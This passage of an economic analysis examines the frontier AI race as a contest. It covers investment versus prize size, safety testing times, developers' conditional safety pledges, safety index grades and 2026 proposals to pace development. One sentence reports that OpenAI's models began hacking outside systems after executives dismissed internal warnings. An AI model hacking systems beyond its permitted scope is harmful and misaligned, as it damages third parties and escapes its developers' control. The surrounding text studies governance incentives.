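| $50 billion | $0.5 trillion | 228% | 114% | 68% |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 114% | 57% | 34% |
| $300 billion | $3 trillion | 38% | 19% | 11% |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 11% | 6% | 3% |

The same two years of spending could therefore be anywhere from a thirtieth of the prize's value to more than twice that value. Most of this range comes from the assumed size of the prize, and serious observers' estimates of it vary at least as widely as the values in the table.

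Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that the developer with the best model may earn little from it, because its customers can switch to a competitor instantly and many of its suppliers have monopolies and can charge high prices. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* likewise calls a first-mover monopoly on superintelligence an optical illusion. If they are right, the top rows of the table are the relevant ones. Someone who expects the first truly powerful AI to bring lasting control over a large part of the economy would choose the bottom row or an even larger prize.

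Investors' valuations offer a rough check. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Anthropic's valuation had reached $380 billion by the spring of 2026. Suppose Anthropic was one of five equal contestants in a lottery and investors valued it only for its chance of winning. If it had already paid for everything it needed, its value would be a fifth of the prize, implying a prize of $1.9 trillion. If it still had to pay the full equilibrium amount, its value would be a twenty-fifth of the prize, implying a prize of $9.5 trillion. If none of the contestants' spending could be recovered, dissipation would be 60% in the first case and 12% in the second.

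This check is weak because Anthropic has customers who would stay if it came second, and because its investors may have misjudged its prospects. Amazon was both its largest investor and its main supplier of computing, and it valued its Anthropic notes partly on its own assumptions. A market price set by investors who sell nothing to the company would be more informative, and a public listing could provide one.

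Even a good estimate of dissipation would not settle whether companies are spending irrationally. Five equal firms in a one-prize lottery should together spend 80% of the prize. If losers recover nothing, spending of $1.14 trillion is consistent with rational competition for a prize of about $1.4 trillion. It is also consistent with a prize of about $830 billion and overspending of 72%, the median in laboratory lotteries, and the companies' accounts would look the same in either case.

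The calculation also covers only two years. BIS compares its scenarios with a projection by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of $3–4 trillion in investment up to 2030. If the prize is $3 trillion and none of the spending is recovered, investment on that scale would raise dissipation from 38% over two years to 100–133% over the longer period, before discounting.

### Real demand or a race for position

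The main argument against the contest explanation is that companies cannot build capacity fast enough for their customers. Klein describes how supplies of graphics chips and memory are tight and manufacturers are investing more in response. Electricity and grid equipment are also in short supply. When existing data centres are busy and new ones can earn back their cost quickly, a company has reason to build more even without a rival.

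Wachter and Wachter use the observed and projected rise in investment to work out how large a productivity boom would match it. If part of the investment comes from a contest, this method would overstate the boom that companies expect. Contest theory and Wachter and Wachter's model attribute the same spending to different causes, so spending data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Scarcity does not help decide between them either, because a contest can create it. TechNode Global reported that Chia Der Jiun, head of Singapore's central bank, said a race to build scale and self-improving models had led to competition for scarce chips and energy and raised the unit cost of computing. Each developer may want more chips mainly because its rivals are buying them. BIS points out that shortages can then cause further over-investment when companies sign long contracts to secure future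 capacity.

Higher prices also mean that tripling spending buys less than three times as much computing. If a chip costs 40 to make and sells for 100, the buyer spends 100 on the contest, but society uses up only 40 in resources. The other 60 is profit for suppliers. Rent dissipation among AI companies can therefore be high while the economy wastes much less. Klein finds that most of the additional spending goes to a few manufacturers, including Nvidia, TSMC and the main memory producers.

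*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that the important question for the wider economy is whether the new capacity raises productivity or duplicates what rivals have built. Several kinds of data would help answer this.

| Evidence | If demand drives spending | If the contest drives spending |
|---|---|---|
| Rental prices of older chips | They hold up as new capacity opens | They fall quickly once developers move their training to newer chips |
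| Who uses the capacity | Mostly paying customers whom suppliers do not finance | Mostly developers training new models, often with suppliers' money |
| Investment plans after a rival's strong release | They follow the company's own orders | They rise even if the company's orders have not changed |
| Similar models from several developers | Customers use all of them | Much of the capacity behind them stays idle |

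Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Training a model can serve future customers as well as help its developer stay ahead of rivals, and a supplier may finance a customer whose sales are sound. Old chips could also lose value simply because new ones are much better.

The most direct test is how a company responds to a rival's release. This requires at least quarterly figures for orders, computing used for training, and computing sold to independent customers. Current totals for capital expenditure combine these uses. If companies reported them separately, researchers could compare investment plans just before and after a surprise release, when the rival's position had changed but existing orders had not. A strong release may also persuade a company that future demand will be higher, so the best releases to study would be those that changed the companies' ranking without showing that AI could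 do anything new.

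## Observed safety effort at frontier developers

Listed companies report capital expenditure every quarter, but developers publish no comparable accounts of safety effort. Outsiders have to judge it from release dates, testing times, written policies and scorecards. This evidence shows that developers feel competitive pressure to relax their precautions, but it is much less clear which developers do so.

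### Time, staff and computing

The time between releases is easy to observe but doesn't reliably show how long each model was tested. Three Gemini 4 models from Google appeared on Artificial Analysis' index within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, but Google may not have hurried their testing. A company that finishes a model every month can test each one for three months and still release one every month.

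The time between finishing a model and releasing it would be a better measure of safety effort, but companies seldom disclose it. OpenAI said it spent about six months on safety work and testing before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. In May 2024, soon after rivals had caught up, it squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, according to the Washington Post. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently had only days to assess new models, and that people close to the work blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

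OpenAI's testing became shorter after it lost its clear lead, which fits the theory. But testing may also have become shorter because GPT-4o was a smaller and more predictable advance than GPT-4, and because automated tests can cover in a day what once took people weeks.

To secure testing time, the American government issued an executive order in June 2026 that encourages developers to give it and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A model's median time at the top has been about seven weeks, so a developer that waited alone would use up three fifths of a typical lead in 30 days and all of it well before 90. If every developer waited equally long, the ranking would stay the same.

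Figures for safety staff and computing are even rarer. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly refused requests for computing power from the team doing this research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to addressing AI's risks, but he gives no number.

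Even good figures on safety effort could mislead. The New York Times reported on the day of OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026 that the company's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI had employed people who saw the danger, but a count of safety staff would not have shown that executives dismissed their warnings.

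### Promises that depend on rivals

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Three of these frameworks have allowed for rivals that take fewer precautions:

- **Anthropic, October 2024.** If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".
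- **Google DeepMind, February 2025.** The company's own adoption of its framework could depend on whether other organisations "adopt similar protocols".
- **OpenAI, April 2025.** If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

Anthropic's reason was that it would add little to an existing risk. This resembles the argument that a shared disaster should not affect a developer's decision, because the developer faces the same danger whether or not it holds back.

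OpenAI said it would adjust its safeguards in response to a rival only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If every developer followed the last condition, none could start a decline in safeguards, since each would have to stay safer than the one it was reacting to. But a single developer that didn't follow it could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

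These clauses prove only that the companies foresaw the pressure. Stronger evidence comes from the July 2026 *AI Safety Index* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. The institute's reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

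Competition is one explanation for the retreat. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Time in February 2026 that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. However, a promise to pause is easy to keep while models are far from the red line and much harder once they are near it, so some companies might have dropped it even without a close rival.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026 signed by more than a thousand people in the industry, describes the same pressure. It states that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the first signatories included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The letter later had 1,171 signatures, including those of Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist,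 Jakub Pachocki.

Amodei's September essay divides Anthropic's commitments as contest theory would predict. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. Limits on the rate of progress, which would put it at a much greater disadvantage in a race, were to come only with coordination, first across the industry and then between countries. Amodei argues that coordination would let developers do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

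Such a statement is weak evidence of what a company would do. An executive who meant to keep racing could also promise to slow down if everyone else did, since that condition may never be met. In November Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop, regardless of what its rivals did, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on the company's own judgement, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

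### Safety grades and position in the race

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison between developers. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. An F counts as 0 and an A+ as 4.3. The table lists each developer's grade and its position in the race up to June 2026, because later changes of leader could not have influenced grades published in July.

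| Developer | Position by June 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Second, one point behind | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google | Third, four points behind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Outside the top three | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Near the frontier since February | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Near the frontier by June | D− | D− | 0.87 |
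| xAI | In the top three in early 2025, later outside it | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Follower since January 2025 | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Fell behind the frontier after 2023 | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The grades partly measure openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a careful but secretive developer would do badly. A small difference in score can also change the grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score is only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. The panel isn't entirely independent of the theory, since one of its seven members, Robert Trager, co-wrote two of the race models discussed earlier.

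The prediction that laggards cut the most corners fits this evidence best. The three most capable developers also have the three highest safety scores, which would happen one time in 84 if the two rankings were unrelated. The gap between third and fourth place is the widest in the table, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the top group had already pulled ahead in the previous edition. xAI dropped out of the leading group, and its grade then fell from a D to an F.

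But the leaders also have more money, larger safety teams and more attention from journalists, any of which could raise their grades. Comparing each company with itself over time avoids some of this problem, but the pattern is less clear. Z.ai's grade fell although it had just caught up with the frontier. Meta's grade rose in July, when it was still outside the top three, and it reached third place only in September. Perhaps Meta already knew stronger models were on the way, but its September ranking cannot have caused its July grade.

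Mistral fits the prediction less well than its F grade suggests. In the models, a laggard is dangerous when it is close enough to win by taking a risk. Mistral is so far behind that it has little to gain from doing so, so limited resources or limited disclosure seem likelier reasons for its grade.

Whether closer competition appears to reduce safety effort depends on whether one compares years or companies. Between 2023 and 2026, the typical lead shrank from about a year to a few weeks, while OpenAI shortened its testing and four developers weakened their pledges, as the theory predicts. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were only four points apart in June, and they have the best safety grades. If closeness were the main influence, they should have had some of the worst. Other differences between the companies may outweigh the effect of closeness, or the leaders may cut back on things that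 those grades do not measure, such as the last few weeks of testing.

OpenAI in 2023 is the only real case for testing the prediction that a clear leader takes more care. It had tested GPT-4 for months and promised a fifth of its computing to safety research, though Fortune reported that it didn't deliver all of that. Anthropic's record suggests that a company's founders and staff may matter more than its place in the race. It had the highest grade in both editions of the index, while its place in the race went from a point behind OpenAI in January 2026 to a point ahead in June.

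Nine companies, only eight of which have two grades, are too few to settle any of these predictions. Every developer is in the same race, so there is also no control group to show how much safety effort companies would make without competition. A better test would compare the hours one company devotes to testing similar models before and after a rival's unexpected success, figures the companies probably already have.

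### When safety helps a developer compete

Some developers have given up some capability for safety. In October 2026 Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

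Moonshot was about three months behind the leaders, and in the contest models a developer in that position would have a reason to reduce its safety effort. But few customers choose a model for its skill at attacking computers, and in December Kimi still led the open-weight models on a general index. The sacrifice therefore did little to weaken Moonshot's position in the race. Moonshot also had a practical reason to act during training, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model or add safeguards later.

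Developers can profit from safety when failures hurt their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Such accidents raise an agency's costs, and both the agency and the developer can pay for training that makes them rarer.

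Suppose two agencies offer fairly similar services, and each one's cost per booking is half the highest price any customer would pay. If one agency cuts its costs by a tenth through safer AI, Tsoy's formulas imply that its profit rises by 28% and its rival's falls by 7%. If both do so, each one's profit rises by only 21%. Part of the benefit of being safer comes from taking customers from the other agency, so in this example competition leads both to invest more in safety than would be best for their joint profit.

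The developer has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because it pays for safety before it negotiates its fees, so its customers keep part of the value it creates. Tsoy finds that it may therefore invest too little. In the model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, although a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

Insurers could increase demand for safety by charging careless users of AI more. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. Companies without cover would have to bear those losses themselves, which should make them more willing to pay for reliable models.

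Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, and the safety grades suggest that this omission matters. The nine developers average 1.3 for preventing current harms, such as those that users encounter, but only 0.4 for existential safety, where six fail and the best grade is a D+. Weak customer demand is unlikely to fully explain this gap, because preventing a catastrophe is also technically harder.

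Safety effort might also help a developer recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) aims for what he calls a race to the top, in which safe practices spread because they attract good people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

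The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but argues that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice whether or not it influenced them, and that rivals would then overestimate its value. He also objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence while encouraging them to be safe. Amodei concedes part of this. He thinks a leader has more influence on others' safety, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company makes such sacrifices sometimes but not always.

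OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company will delay its stock market listing until it can "make confident safety decisions". That suggests he expects public shareholders to press for speed. But according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it was still competing for capital despite the delay.

### Attempts to change the contest

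Several proposals in 2026 aimed to change the developers' incentives, and each would alter a different part of the models.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter asks the American government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow AI research. Tools that detect whether a rival has slowed down would shorten the period in which it could secretly pull ahead. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This could raise what Fudenberg and Koh call trust, the probability that a rival is willing to stop. The effect may be small because employees who sign cannot commit their employers.

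Embedded evaluators would reduce secrecy more directly, because they would see AI models before release and could check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. This gives outsiders more information about Anthropic, but Anthropic still learns nothing about its rivals, so the arrangement alone cannot yet support the mutual restraint described in the contest models.

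The White House Accord on Super Intelligence targets safety effort. Its six signatories agreed to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and it sets no penalties, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only a start, while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

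Gan points out that the accord doesn't change the reward for speed, so developers could use safer methods to go faster. In his model, if audits made safety research 25% more productive and labs kept devoting 50% of their computing to capability research, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, the labs raise that share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so customers cannot reward the safer developers, and rivals learn nothing that would help them trust one another.

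Amodei's November proposals go further because they also cover the speed of development. He suggests legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader pacing of the frontier. The speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A developer that waited that long alone would usually lose first place, but a law that made all developers wait would work like Gan's common rule, which slows everyone without changing the order.

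Amodei rejects a general pause. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Liability makes developers expect to bear more of the damage they cause, so it should make them more cautious about accidents whose victims can sue. It does much less to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the call to slow down comes from the company that is winning. Contest theory gives his suspicion some support, because a common slowdown keeps the companies in their current order, and a leader may gain more from that than a follower. But Altman and Elon Musk, who leads xAI's owner SpaceX, also responded favourably to the September essay, although neither had Anthropic's lead to protect. Their support did not require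 them to give anything up at that stage.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on November 30. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each successive limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

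This would cap the lead that any developer could gain, which might create a new danger. Developers waiting at the same limit would know they were level, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that is when developers are most tempted to give up precautions. OpenAI's plan avoids this only if someone can verify the safeguards, because developers would then need them to move ahead and could not skip them when rushed.

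Kaplan answered four days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, which slightly reduces the secrecy between the two rivals. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Capping it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. Part of the contest would therefore shift to gains that the cap doesn't limit.

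Any agreement among developers also carries a legal risk. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

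The suit raises the cost of coordinating but not of racing. Even if it fails, it may discourage conversations that could help developers trust one another. Gan suggests that the law could distinguish agreements about safety standards and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. That distinction would be hard to draw, because slowing research also delays the better products that the subscribers are paying for. Legislation would avoid part of the problem, because a company can obey a legal limit on the pace of research without making an agreement with its competitors.
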